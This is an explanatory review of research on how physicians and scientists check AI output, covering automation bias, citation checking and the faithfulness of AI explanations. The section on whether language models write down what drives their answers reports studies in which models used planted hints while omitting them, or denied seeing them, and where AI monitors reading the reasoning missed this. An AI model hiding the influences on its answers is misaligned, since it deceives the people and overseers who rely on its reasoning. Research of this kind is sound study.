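The evidence doesn't settle which display suits physicians best. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports for MIT News that physicians' accuracy rose most, by 25.8 points, with the prediction alone. It rose by 17.7 points with written reasons, but the difference was not statistically significant. Written reasons may also have helped physicians judge their own accuracy, since the correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons and only 0.08 without AI. If explanations help physicians know which of their answers to doubt,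 they could be useful in disagreements with the AI even without raising average accuracy. This evidence is limited, however, because it comes from one group of physicians who saw 12 photographs each.

Specialists may benefit more from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues compared AI support with and without explanations for 76 dermatologists. Average accuracy was 79.9% with plain predictions and 82.7% with explanations, but 34 dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

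### Who answers first

The calculations above assume that the expert reached her answer without seeing the AI's. If she saw the AI's answer first, it may have influenced hers, so she can no longer count their agreement as a second opinion.

Xu and colleagues tested both orders. In the *human-first* condition, participants gave their own answer, then saw the AI's output and answered again. In the *AI-first* condition, they saw the photograph and the AI's output together, answered, and reconsidered with the output hidden. For both lay people and physicians, final accuracy was about the same in the two conditions.

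The order may have affected how closely people followed the AI. Among lay people, the deferential share was on average 8.4 points higher when the AI's answer came first. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, in the group that saw written reasons. After adjustment for age, experience and other differences, this rise was 12 points (p = 0.15), and neither it nor the lay people's rise was statistically significant. Among physicians who saw only the prediction, the adjusted share hardly changed with the order.

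The preprint overstates the findings on order when it calls them "clear evidence" that clinicians should answer first. Columbia DBMI's article likewise presents the effect on physicians as established. A 19-point rise would matter if it were real, but the study's results are also consistent with no rise, and the study relies on the same flawed measure of deference.

There is still a decent case for having experts record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. Doing so didn't reduce accuracy here, and it leaves a record of what the expert thought before the AI could influence her. After a few hundred cases, a hospital could compare those records with later test results to find out whether the physician or the AI tends to be right when they disagree. With only the final answers, it couldn't tell whether a physician had caught the AI's errors or copied its correct answers.

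Answering before seeing the AI's answer takes time, and a radiologist with three minutes per patient may not have enough. It could also make people cling to their first answer. Zewe's article suggests asking the user for a hypothesis and then having the AI point out other conditions to consider. This might help because the expert could consider more possibilities without admitting she was wrong, but the experiment did not test it.

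### Specialists who followed wrong suggestions

In an earlier mammography experiment, wrong advice did far more visible damage. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made the ratings up. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

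| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were right, so a department that looked only at those cases could overestimate its least experienced radiologists. Experience made a clear difference only when the suggestions were wrong, and even then the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong.

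This result seems to contradict the one for Xu's physicians because the two studies measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues compared right advice with wrong advice, so part of the gap they found is the benefit of right advice. Xu and colleagues compared wrong advice with no advice. By the mammography study's measure, Xu's physicians look much less resistant. When they saw only the AI's prediction, right advice changed their accuracy by about 35 points more than wrong advice did, compared with a gap of 37 points for the very experienced radiologists.

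Other differences may matter too. The radiologists were working in their own specialty and were highly accurate to begin with, so their accuracy had further to fall. They had also just seen the system get ten cases right in a row, which gave them reason to trust it. A BI-RADS rating is a judgement on a scale, so a suggestion that differs slightly from the radiologist's own may be easier to accept than the name of a different disease. Dratsch and colleagues also chose which suggestions would be wrong, whereas Xu's AI made its own errors. Those errors tended to occur when symptoms were atypical or the photograph contained irrelevant features, and people sometimes did better in such cases.

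Neither study shows how often specialists follow wrong advice in practice. Sánchez points out that the radiologists' ratings had no consequences for patients and that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. Specialists might find rarer errors easier to resist because the system causes less trouble, or harder because they don't expect them.

People respond similarly to bad advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, reduced physicians' accuracy by similar amounts. Training may not be enough to prevent this, since physicians who had taken an AI-literacy course still reasoned worse when a chatbot gave them wrong suggestions.

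Overruling the AI also takes effort. In an eye-tracking study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatologists had a higher cognitive load when they disagreed with the AI. Dratsch, quoted by RSNA, the radiological society that published the mammography study, suggests reducing automation bias through measures such as showing users how probable each output is and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. An accurate probability for each case would help an expert decide which disagreements deserve the effort.

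Experts can also defer to an AI when it flags nothing. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the readers seem to have taken a missing prompt as confirmation that there was no cancer.

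### Overruling an AI that is right

An expert who never defers to the AI will avoid these errors but make others. With AI help, the physicians in Xu's study ranked the right diagnosis first in about 33% of cases, although the AI was right in about 79%. Some physicians may have listed the AI's diagnosis second or third, but their three choices together included the right diagnosis only about 60% of the time. They could have added the AI's suggestion to the list with little downside.

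This caution could lead physicians to reject a lot of correct advice, as the disagreement calculation shows. If the AI is right 79% of the time, the physician 11.5%, and their errors are independent, then among the disagreements that one of them gets right, the AI is right about 29 times for every time the physician is. The physicians couldn't have known this, and few would have guessed that their own accuracy on these photographs was so low. But some of their resistance to wrong advice may have been resistance to advice in general.

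Sánchez describes a similar result in a trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Their median score was 76% when they could consult GPT-4 and 74% when they couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The model is now old, and written cases leave out much of what a physician learns by talking to a patient, but the physicians clearly failed to use much of the model's ability. Goh and colleagues suggest that some physicians prompted it badly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

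Sánchez proposes that AI help is easiest to use when the expert can check it with little effort. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on an image in seconds. Checking a proposed diagnosis for a complex case may take almost as much reasoning as making it from scratch, so a physician without time for that relies on either her own view or the AI's. This would explain why experts sometimes follow AI too much and sometimes too little, though no study has tested the proposal directly.

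All these comparisons assume that somebody, usually another expert, knows the right answer. That expert can be wrong too. For example, if physicists mark an AI's answers to difficult calculations against their own solutions, an answer that differs from theirs will count as wrong even if the mistake is in their solution.

If the AI is accurate enough, a disagreement will usually mean that the expert has made a mistake. Suppose a grader checks the AI's answers against reference solutions. If the AI is right 98% of the time and the reference solutions 95%, with independent errors, the AI will be right in about seven out of ten disagreements. A grader who counts every disagreement as an AI error will therefore usually be marking a correct answer wrong.

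When a physicist and an AI disagree, the physicist can work through both derivations to find the faulty step. A physician who disagrees with an AI about a photograph of a mole has no derivations to compare and may need a biopsy. In either case, the disagreement is a reason to check the expert's answer as well as the AI's.

Graders who recheck only the mismatches will miss cases where the AI's answer matches a mistaken solution. To find those, they would also have to recheck a sample of the answers on which everyone agreed.

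## Checking the sources an AI cites

A cited source gives an expert something besides her own reasoning to check an AI's answer against. She can go over her reasoning again when she disagrees with the AI, but that won't help if she has no view of her own or has made the same mistake as the AI. Primary care physicians interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* found it reassuring to check an AI's references. How much this should reassure them depends on how thoroughly they checked.

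### From the claim to the evidence

In an invented case, a doctor asks an AI about a patient who has frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack. According to the answer, such heartbeats raise the risk of sudden death, so flecainide, a real drug that suppresses them, will help the patient live longer. The answer cites a study of heart attack survivors and a trial of flecainide.

The doctor has to split the answer into separate claims before she can check it. It makes three: people with frequent extra heartbeats die suddenly more often, flecainide suppresses the extra beats, and flecainide lengthens life. The citations cover the first two claims, but neither covers the claim about longer life. Software can do some of this work. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* presents a system that splits a long medical answer into single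 facts and traces each one to a source.

The expert then opens the sources. In *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about a urological condition, two reviewers opened the source for every citation and recorded separately whether it was the one cited and whether it contained the information. Sometimes the link led to a different source that did contain the information, so a reader who made only one of these checks would have either rejected a supported statement or missed a false reference.

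Finding the right passage can take a while. Searching for "extra heartbeats" fails if the paper uses the term "ventricular premature complexes". If the number is in a table, the expert also needs to read the headings to see which patients and what period it covers.

Once an expert has found the cited passage, she compares it with the claim. A difference in wording may reverse the meaning. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) reports that GPT-4 claimed the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, citing a source that concluded the opposite. The source may also be about something slightly different. In another Stanford HAI example, the model recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for one type of defibrillator, but the source discussed only another type, which uses less current.

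The strength of the evidence matters too. A study that follows heart attack survivors can show that those with more extra heartbeats die more often, but badly damaged heart muscle could cause both the extra beats and the deaths. The word "raise" in the AI's answer implies that the extra beats cause the deaths, which the study doesn't show.

Apart from that word, both citations are accurate. Flecainide does suppress extra heartbeats, and people who have many of them after a heart attack do die more often. But the conclusion is wrong, and to find that out, the doctor has to look beyond the AI's list for a trial that counted deaths among people taking the drug. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared flecainide and a similar drug with a placebo in patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. More of the patients on the drugs died.

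A current model would probably mention this trial because it is famous. With a newer drug, the doctor might find nothing, and she couldn't easily tell whether nobody had run the trial or her search had missed it.

In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, the physician Ashoo (2026) separates checking the sources from checking how the AI interpreted them and whether its conclusion follows. Ashoo considers the sources straightforward to check but doubts that anyone has time to check the conclusion. If a doctor has to read the studies and work out the answer herself, she gains little by asking the AI. She can do part of the check quickly, though. Asking whether any cited source measured how long patients lived would have exposed the gap in the flecainide answer in a minute or two. Ashoo also notes that there is little direct evidence on how well physicians spot a wrong conclusion when all the citations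 are accurate.

### How often the sources support the claims

Stanford HAI's two examples come from SourceCheckup, an automated system for checking medical citations. The researchers put 1,200 medical questions to five language models, split the responses into statements, and had GPT-4 judge whether the cited sources supported each one. GPT-4's judgments matched the consensus of a group of physicians more often than the physicians agreed with each other. For the best of the five models, a version of GPT-4 that searched the web first, up to 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of responses contained at least one unsupported statement. It did worst on questions from a Reddit forum, where only 30% of its responses were fully supported. Many of those questions were lay questions without a clear answer.

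Those models are now obsolete. Newer systems that search for sources seem to do better, judging by the lower rates of unsupported claims that Jeong found for AI agents. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since Jeong counted citations and used different questions.

Models that cite from memory still make many errors. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, published in August 2026, examined 300 references that three models gave without searching. Errors appeared in 23% of DeepSeek-V3's references, 69% of GPT-5.3's and 73% of Grok-4's. Half of Grok-4's references were entirely made up, compared with 8% of DeepSeek-V3's. Error rates also varied greatly by topic. Grok-4 made no errors in its references on severe brain injury, but every reference it gave on brain monitoring contained an error. The samples for each topic were small, but checking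 a model's references on one subject may reveal little about their accuracy on another.

A correct answer doesn't guarantee correct references. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 beat the average score of senior trainees on an orthopaedic exam, but that a third of its references were invented or misrepresented. These faulty references appeared with right answers as well as wrong ones.

Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, found that only 60% to 65% of AI-generated medical judgements had support in the source documents. The study didn't test citations, although Ashoo quotes this result under a heading about correct citations. Three OpenAI models read reports of 97 randomised trials and filled in a standard form for assessing *risk of bias*, the chance that a trial's design or conduct distorted its result.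 For each judgement, software retrieved the five passages of the report that best matched the model's wording, and GPT-5 decided whether they supported the judgement.

The software probably missed some support because it retrieved too few passages. The support rate rose when it retrieved three passages instead of one, and rose again with five, so retrieving more might have raised the rate further. Some judgements also have no sentence in the report to support them. Researchers rarely describe their own trial as biased, and if a model answers that the report doesn't mention how they assigned patients to groups, there is no passage to quote.

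When Liang and colleagues reduced GPT-5's overall verdicts to two categories, GPT-5 matched the human reviewers every time, but the retrieved passages supported only about 63% of its verdicts. An unsupported verdict may well be right, but a reviewer who wants to check it has no passage to start from.

### Tools that find the passage

Building a dataset from scientific papers can require thousands of these checks. In *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets*, Bölücü, Irons and colleagues (2026) present SCILIRE, a system from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. A scientist uploads papers and names the columns of a table, such as "plant" and "insect pest". A language model fills in the table, and the scientist checks and corrects the entries. SCILIRE then uses the corrected entries as examples for processing further papers.

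It offers three aids for checking. One is *fuzzy matching*, which shows how closely each entry matches the text of the paper. An entry without a close match may be invented. But fuzzy matching compares only characters, so it can miss errors and flag correct entries. If the paper gives a temperature of 27 °C and the table has 72 °C, the entry is wrong but looks similar. If the paper mentions "a dozen seedlings" and the table has "12", the entry is right but matches poorly.

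SCILIRE can also retrieve the three paragraphs that share the most important words with an entry. It ranks them with BM25, a formula long used in search engines. Rare words count for more than common ones. In a paper of 40 paragraphs, one common version of the formula gives a word that appears in two paragraphs about nine times the weight of a word that appears in 30. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and the formula lowers the scores of long paragraphs because they contain more words to match. SCILIRE puts the matching words in bold.

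BM25 doesn't account for what words mean together, so a paragraph reporting that an insect does not attack wheat scores about as well as one reporting that it does. If the table has the insect's English name and the paper uses the Latin one, the right paragraph may not appear. The scientist still has to read the results, though reading three paragraphs is much quicker than searching a whole paper.

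A language model will also write an explanation on request. SCILIRE prompts the model to find the paragraph that shows the entry is correct, even though there may not be one.

Bölücü and colleagues followed scientists in four fields as they used SCILIRE for their own work. The table compares the scientists' first round of checking, before the system had any corrected examples, with the last round of the pilot phase.

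| Field | Papers | Values the scientist edited (first → last round) | Minutes per paper (first → last round) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 42 | 30% → 20% | 6 → 7 |
| Environmental studies | 20 | 35% → 3% | 13 → 3 |
| Biochemistry | 18 | 7% → 5% | 11 → 3 |
| Medical manufacturing | 15 | 12% → 25% | 6 → 9 |

The paper states that edits and time both fell in three of the four cases, but by these figures time fell in only two, although the average time across the cases fell over the first 20 papers. The AI may have improved with the corrected examples, but the scientists may also have become quicker with practice, or less careful. The study doesn't report how many errors remained in the finished tables.

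The scientists told the developers that they weren't prepared to accept the AI's results without checking them. Some preferred to check the original PDF and others the retrieved paragraphs, and they used one or the other before most decisions to accept or reject a record. Their caution was reasonable, because in a separate test on 18 existing datasets, GPT-5's tables scored an average of 16 out of 100 without corrected examples and 22 with them. The measure accepts only exact matches, so it penalises harmless differences in wording, and newer models would probably do better, but scores this low still leave a lot to check.

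An agricultural scientist with more than 6,000 papers to process, too many to do by hand, estimated that SCILIRE had cut two or three months of work to one. But checking the AI's results for 6,000 papers, at seven minutes each, would take 700 hours. SCILIRE lets users export the later batches unchecked, and users with that many papers may have little choice but to do so.

### Three aids compared

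Several members of the SCILIRE team also tested how well such aids work. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 members of the public in the United States and showed them AI-generated answers about three popular articles on threatened animals. Each article had five answers, covering the study's location, the technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. Participants had to mark each answer as correct or incorrect.

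The AI's original answers were all correct, so the researchers had the model write plausible wrong ones and mixed them in until about 30% of the answers were wrong. One article described an experiment in Scotland to protect the capercaillie, a large grouse, by feeding its predators. The correct answer was that the feeding cut the share of nests lost to predators from 53% to 22%. The wrong answer was that breeding success rose by 35%.

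Each participant had either the full article, the three paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest, or a written explanation from a small language model. People with the paragraphs or the explanation couldn't open the article.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
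| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers detected (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The calculated rows come from the accuracy and acceptance rates. For every 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, the people with written explanations accepted 86.5 and judged 80.8 correctly. They must therefore have accepted about 69 of the 70 right answers and 18 of the 30 wrong ones.

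The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but people made very different kinds of mistakes depending on what they were shown. Out of 100 answers, people with the explanation accepted about 18 wrong ones, compared with eight for the full article and six for the paragraphs. People with the paragraphs tended to make the opposite mistake, rejecting about 11 right answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that these people may have said no when the paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm an answer.

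The participants probably couldn't tell that the written explanation was worse at exposing errors. All three groups were about equally confident in their judgements, and people trusted the explanation as much as others trusted the full article. The type of aid made little difference to accuracy on simple answers, such as where the study took place, but on lists and summaries, people with the full article did clearly better than people with the explanation.

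The prompt helps explain this result. The researchers told the model to justify why each answer was appropriate, including the wrong ones. It sometimes explained why an answer was wrong anyway, but most readers of a wrong answer would have seen an argument for it. The participants had read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so they had good reason to mistake an argument for a check. A model told to look for errors, or to argue both sides, might have helped them more, but the experiment didn't test one.

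The participants weren't experts either, and had little at stake. A biologist who builds a dataset for her own research would know the subject better and care more about errors, so she might be harder to persuade. Irons and colleagues call for tests with such users.

If the same rates held for an AI that was right 95% of the time, people with the full article would catch nearly four of the five errors in 100 answers, but they would also reject about nine right answers. That is worthwhile if someone rechecks the rejected answers, but not if they are deleted. With explanations, people would catch two errors and reject about two right answers. People might behave differently with a more accurate AI, though, and would probably accept more of its answers.

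### Whether people open the source

Irons and colleagues left out articles for which participants hadn't opened the aid, so their results describe only people who looked. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) recorded how often people look. They gave 208 lay participants eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, the screen showed an AI verdict of true or false, a certainty score and two boxes that participants could open to see the evidence. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants also saw written reasons for the verdict, others saw reasons for the certainty score, and the rest saw no explanation. All participants then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

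Among participants, 64% opened both pieces of evidence for every claim, and only three people opened none. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the evidence was behind links to other websites. In those studies, between 10% and 28% of people clicked the links, and about 7% did so for health questions.

Putting the evidence on the same page probably helped, but less than the comparison suggests. These participants were there to evaluate an AI and had up to five minutes for each claim, while someone who asks a chatbot a question at work has less reason to open its sources. In an early trial, people focused so much on the evidence that they ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to make them consider both.

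People given a written explanation were less likely to open all the evidence (55% to 57% did, compared with 83% of those without one). But the explanations didn't clearly make people easier to mislead. People used the AI's wrong verdicts 36% of the time without an explanation, 39% with reasons for the verdict and 32% with reasons for the certainty score, and these differences could be due to chance.

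This result looks more favorable to written explanations than the one from Irons and colleagues. One likely reason is that Warren's explanations quoted the evidence, which was a click away, so readers could see where the AI had misread it. Some participants reported catching errors in the AI's logic this way. The tasks also differed. People could choose "do more research" without knowing that a verdict was wrong, so a vague doubt was enough to avoid the error. Even with the evidence on the same page, people used more than a third of the wrong verdicts.

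Participants complained that they couldn't see where the evidence came from. The researchers had removed the names of the sources so that people wouldn't rely on familiar ones, and had told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Some people took the presence of statistics as a sign of a respectable source. An expert would normally see the authors and the journal, and would know that statistics alone don't make a source reliable, but we can't tell from the study how much this would improve her decisions.

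### Literature beside the AI's advice

Qian Yang and colleagues applied a similar idea to clinical decisions in *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems* (2023). They found that clinicians often refer to the scientific literature when checking one another's suggestions. They then designed a tool to help clinicians check an AI's suggestions in the same way, following an earlier proof of concept, *Clinical Evidence Engine* (2021). The new tool shows the patient's history and test results, the AI's suggested diagnosis and treatment, and relevant evidence from published research, which it gathers with the help of GPT-3, a 2020 language model.

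Checking cited sources suits clinicians because they know how to read a trial report, whereas few know how to judge a list of factor scores. They also learn about the treatment instead of the model. But they can't tell from a paper whether the AI has misread the patient's record, and there may be no relevant trial for a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses.

A tool that searches for papers supporting the AI's suggestion will often find some, as the two genuine citations for flecainide show. It would be fairer to leave out the AI's choice of drug and search for evidence on which treatments help people with extra heartbeats live longer after a heart attack.

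## Checking the reasons an AI gives

AI systems often give reasons for an answer without citing a source. A model that reads chest X-rays might report pneumonia and give as its reason that part of the right lung looks white. No paper can confirm this about a particular patient, but a radiologist can look at the image and decide whether she agrees. If she does, she has learned something about the patient but much less about the model, which may have reached its answer in some other way.

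### A textbook reason and a scanner mark

Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict pneumonia from 1,000 chest X-rays. Staff took 400 of them at the bedside, because the patients were too ill to go to the X-ray room, using a portable machine that prints a small mark in the corner of every image. Of these 400 patients, 300 had pneumonia, compared with 60 of the other 600. A model that ignored the lungs and predicted pneumonia whenever it found the mark would be right about 300 patients with the mark and 540 without it, or 84% of all patients.

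A new patient with pneumonia has an X-ray at the bedside. The model predicts pneumonia, and an attached language model generates an explanation: a white area in the lower right lung suggests infection. The radiologist sees the white area and agrees. The reason is true, matches the textbook and supports the diagnosis, but the model would have predicted pneumonia even if the lungs had been clear.

Someone has to change the X-ray and run the model again to find out whether its prediction depended on the white area in the lung or on a mark elsewhere in the image. Suppose the model first puts the probability of pneumonia at 90%. If covering the white area leaves the figure at 90%, but erasing the mark lowers it to 15%, the prediction depended on the mark. Covering or erasing part of an image can confuse a model for unrelated reasons, so it also helps to add the mark to X-rays of healthy lungs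 and see whether the probability rises.

The model's dependence on the mark doesn't harm this patient, because the radiologist has confirmed the pneumonia herself. But she may decide that the model can recognize pneumonia and check the next hundred cases less carefully. In a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone, and where 30% of the patients have pneumonia, a model that relied only on the mark would diagnose it in all of them and be wrong for 70% of them.

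A small study suggests that doctors judge models this way. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students whether they would recommend or reject hypothetical models. For each model, participants saw a heat map and a score for how faithfully the map described the model. The researchers had drawn the maps, made up the scores and told everyone that all the models were 97% accurate.

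The doctors rated the chest X-ray models on a scale from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). When the heat map's colour was on the relevant part of the lung instead of an irrelevant area, their ratings were 1.8 points higher for faithful maps and 1.1 points higher for unfaithful ones. Faithfulness made a difference of 0.8 points when the colour was in the right place and 0.1 when it wasn't, neither of which was statistically significant. One doctor wrote that the heat maps were "more important than any F value stats", meaning the faithfulness scores. But a map with a faithfulness score near zero describes almost nothing about the model, so colour in the right place is no reason to recommend the model.

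Han and colleagues also conclude that lay people base their trust on faithfulness. The evidence is thin, since only one of the four relevant comparisons was significant. That comparison came from a task in which doctors served as the lay people and had to tell male from female monarch butterflies.

### Whether language models write down what drives their answers

Researchers can plant the equivalent of the scanner mark in a question for a language model by adding a hint, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. They then compare the model's answers with and without the hint. If the model switches to B and its reasoning never mentions the expert, the reasoning has left out something that influenced the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2025 in which this happened often. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026)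 describes cases in which models wrote that they saw no hint in the question while using one.

Many current models write a long working text, often called *thinking*, before a shorter answer for the user, and the thinking can reveal more about such influences than the answer does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives results from a companion study of 12 openly available models and six kinds of hint. A keyword search found that 87.5% of the thinking texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. A physician who sees only the answer may miss an influence recorded in the thinking. A keyword search can also count texts that mention a hint in order to reject it, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

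Models that reason at length may be more faithful than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three such models did substantially better than models without this kind of reasoning, though it covered only one type of hint. Reading the full reasoning may still not be enough to tell whether a model used a hint. In earlier work that *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes, researchers trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity. After the model had finished reasoning, the classifier was better than an AI monitor that read the whole text at predicting whether the model had used a hint.

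Experts also want to know which reasoning steps matter when nobody has planted a hint in the question. Du and colleagues measured this for mathematics problems by having a model continue its solution 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, then counting how often each set of continuations reached the model's original final answer. The step's *advantage* is A = Q − V, where Q is the share of continuations from after the step that reach that answer and V is the share from before it.

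Two steps in one geometry problem looked almost the same, because in both the model suspected a mistake and proposed to check for it. In the first, it proposed checking the problem setup, which did not change its chance of reaching the final answer. In the second, it proposed checking the coordinates of a single point, which led it to find a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

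Du and colleagues then tested whether other language models could identify the influential steps by reading the solution. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible with such noisy measurements. A model trained for the task did fairly well on solutions with wrong answers but poorly on those with right answers. The study didn't test human readers, but if they have the same difficulty, an expert who approves of a correct solution can't tell which parts of it the model needed.

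However, the measure can miss steps that a model needs. Suppose a model can't solve a problem without a certain multiplication but carries it out in all 50 continuations. Writing down the multiplication then has an advantage of zero. Du and colleagues found that with thinking switched on, a small model was likely to reach the right answer from the first step in 61% of its solutions, compared with 24% without thinking. They describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins, but the model may instead have done the necessary work very reliably afterwards. All the models in the study were small, so the figures may not apply to the best systems of late 2026.

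Du and colleagues also found that, in solutions that ended in a wrong answer, the statement of the final answer was the type of step most likely to be influential. They suggest that non-thinking models often invent a wrong answer at the end instead of deriving it from the earlier steps. An expert who has approved every step should therefore still check that the answer follows from them.

### Scoring reasons against expert criteria

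Experts can't read every explanation a widely used system produces, so researchers have tried to automate part of the checking. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that scores an explanation by how closely it matches what experts in the field look for. It covers seven tasks in medicine, psychology and cosmology, including predicting which patients will develop *sepsis*, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

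For each task, an AI research tool drafted a list of criteria from the literature, and experts corrected it. One criterion for sepsis is that people over 65 are at greater risk. A language model, GPT-5-mini, uses the list to score each explanation. It splits the explanation into single claims, removes those that the patient's data don't support or that don't help explain the prediction, and matches the rest to the criteria. It then labels each group of matched claims as complete (1 point), partial (0.5) or none (0). A claim that belongs to several groups gets its highest score, and the explanation's score is the average over all its claims, counting removed claims as zero.

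The table applies the method to an invented explanation.

| Claim | What happens to it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is 72 | Matches the criterion on age | 1 |
| Her temperature is 39.1 °C | Meets, together with her pulse, a criterion that requires at least two warning signs | 1 |
| Her pulse is 118 | Meets the same criterion | 1 |
| She seems anxious | Matches no criterion | 0 |
| She is at high risk of sepsis | Filtered out because it only repeats the prediction | 0 |

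The explanation scores 3/5, or 0.6. If the patient were 64, the claim about her age might count as partial, which would lower the score to 0.5.

A high score is evidence that most of the claims fit the patient's data and concern things experts consider relevant. The method therefore helps find explanations full of invented or irrelevant detail. But it compares the text only with the criteria and the patient's data, so the X-ray model that relied on a scanner mark could get a perfect score by giving a textbook reason.

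The score also doesn't measure whether the explanation leaves out anything important. The explanation "the patient is at risk because she is 72" could score 1.0 by itself, even if her other results were all reassuring. A sound reason that isn't yet on the experts' list would count as irrelevant, which is a drawback in research, where the aim is often to find new reasons.

High scores don't reliably go with right answers either. Havaldar and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that the correlations between score and accuracy were mostly small or statistically insignificant. They take this as a sign that today's best models don't rely on expert reasoning, but the result can't show that, because the explanations may not describe the reasoning the models relied on.

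The method has had only modest testing. Pairs of doctoral students in machine learning, trained by the experts, checked 35 examples and largely agreed with the method's results. The experts reviewed 10 to 20 claims for each task and also mostly agreed, though reaching agreement in medicine took extra rounds of revision because a judgement often depends on several symptoms together.

### Reasons that let a person check the answer

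*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that, for a single decision, an explanation is useful if it helps the person verify the AI's answer, and that it hardly matters whether the explanation describes the model accurately. The paper gives the example of an AI that is asked whether any path leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit, and answers yes. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws a path, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

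Finding a path may take a long search, but checking one takes only as long as following it. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving these problems, but a computer can check a proposed solution quickly.

An explanation that lets a person check an AI's answer can help the two do better together than either does alone. Suppose a person solves 80 out of 100 mazes correctly and an AI solves 70. If the AI's explanations let her recognise all 70 of its right answers, and she solves the other 30 mazes at her usual rate, she gets 94 right.

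Real checks are rarely that complete. A path that crosses a wall shows that the AI has made a mistake, but another path may still exist. If the AI answers that there is no path, it has nothing to draw. Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where the AI must choose the closest one. They expect that drawing the path to the AI's chosen exit would help little, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help a lot. The person could then compare the three lengths, but couldn't easily see whether the AI had missed a shorter path to one of the exits.

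Most explanations in medicine give the user less to check than a path does. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that labels a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The reviewer did praise the effects but went on to call the film terrible, so the highlight isn't enough to verify the AI's answer. A similar-looking highlight is enough when the question is where Albert Einstein was born, because the reader can verify the answer from one sentence in a trusted source.

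To support the argument, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judge that the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer in five of these tasks, and in all five, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks. In those three, people working with the AI also outperformed both when shown only its answer and confidence score, so the explanations may have added nothing.

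The match is so neat partly because Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves, apparently knowing the results. Two of the experiments used written reasons to help people answer multiple-choice questions about long texts, but Fok and Weld count only one as allowing verification. The successful one let people question the AI, which may well make checking easier, but nobody measured how easy it was. Since Fok and Weld also treat verifiability as a matter of degree, they could explain almost any success by saying that the explanation made checking easier. A fairer test would measure how quickly and accurately people can check each explanation before looking at whether it improved their decisions.

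Another objection is that an explanation is deceptive if it misdescribes the model. Fok and Weld reply that people often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards, and that the justification can still be good enough to verify the answer. This is convincing for a single maze or patient, but hospitals use the same model thousands of times and can't check every answer in full, so they also need to know whether the model relies on scanner marks. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help find faults in a model and predict how well it will work elsewhere.

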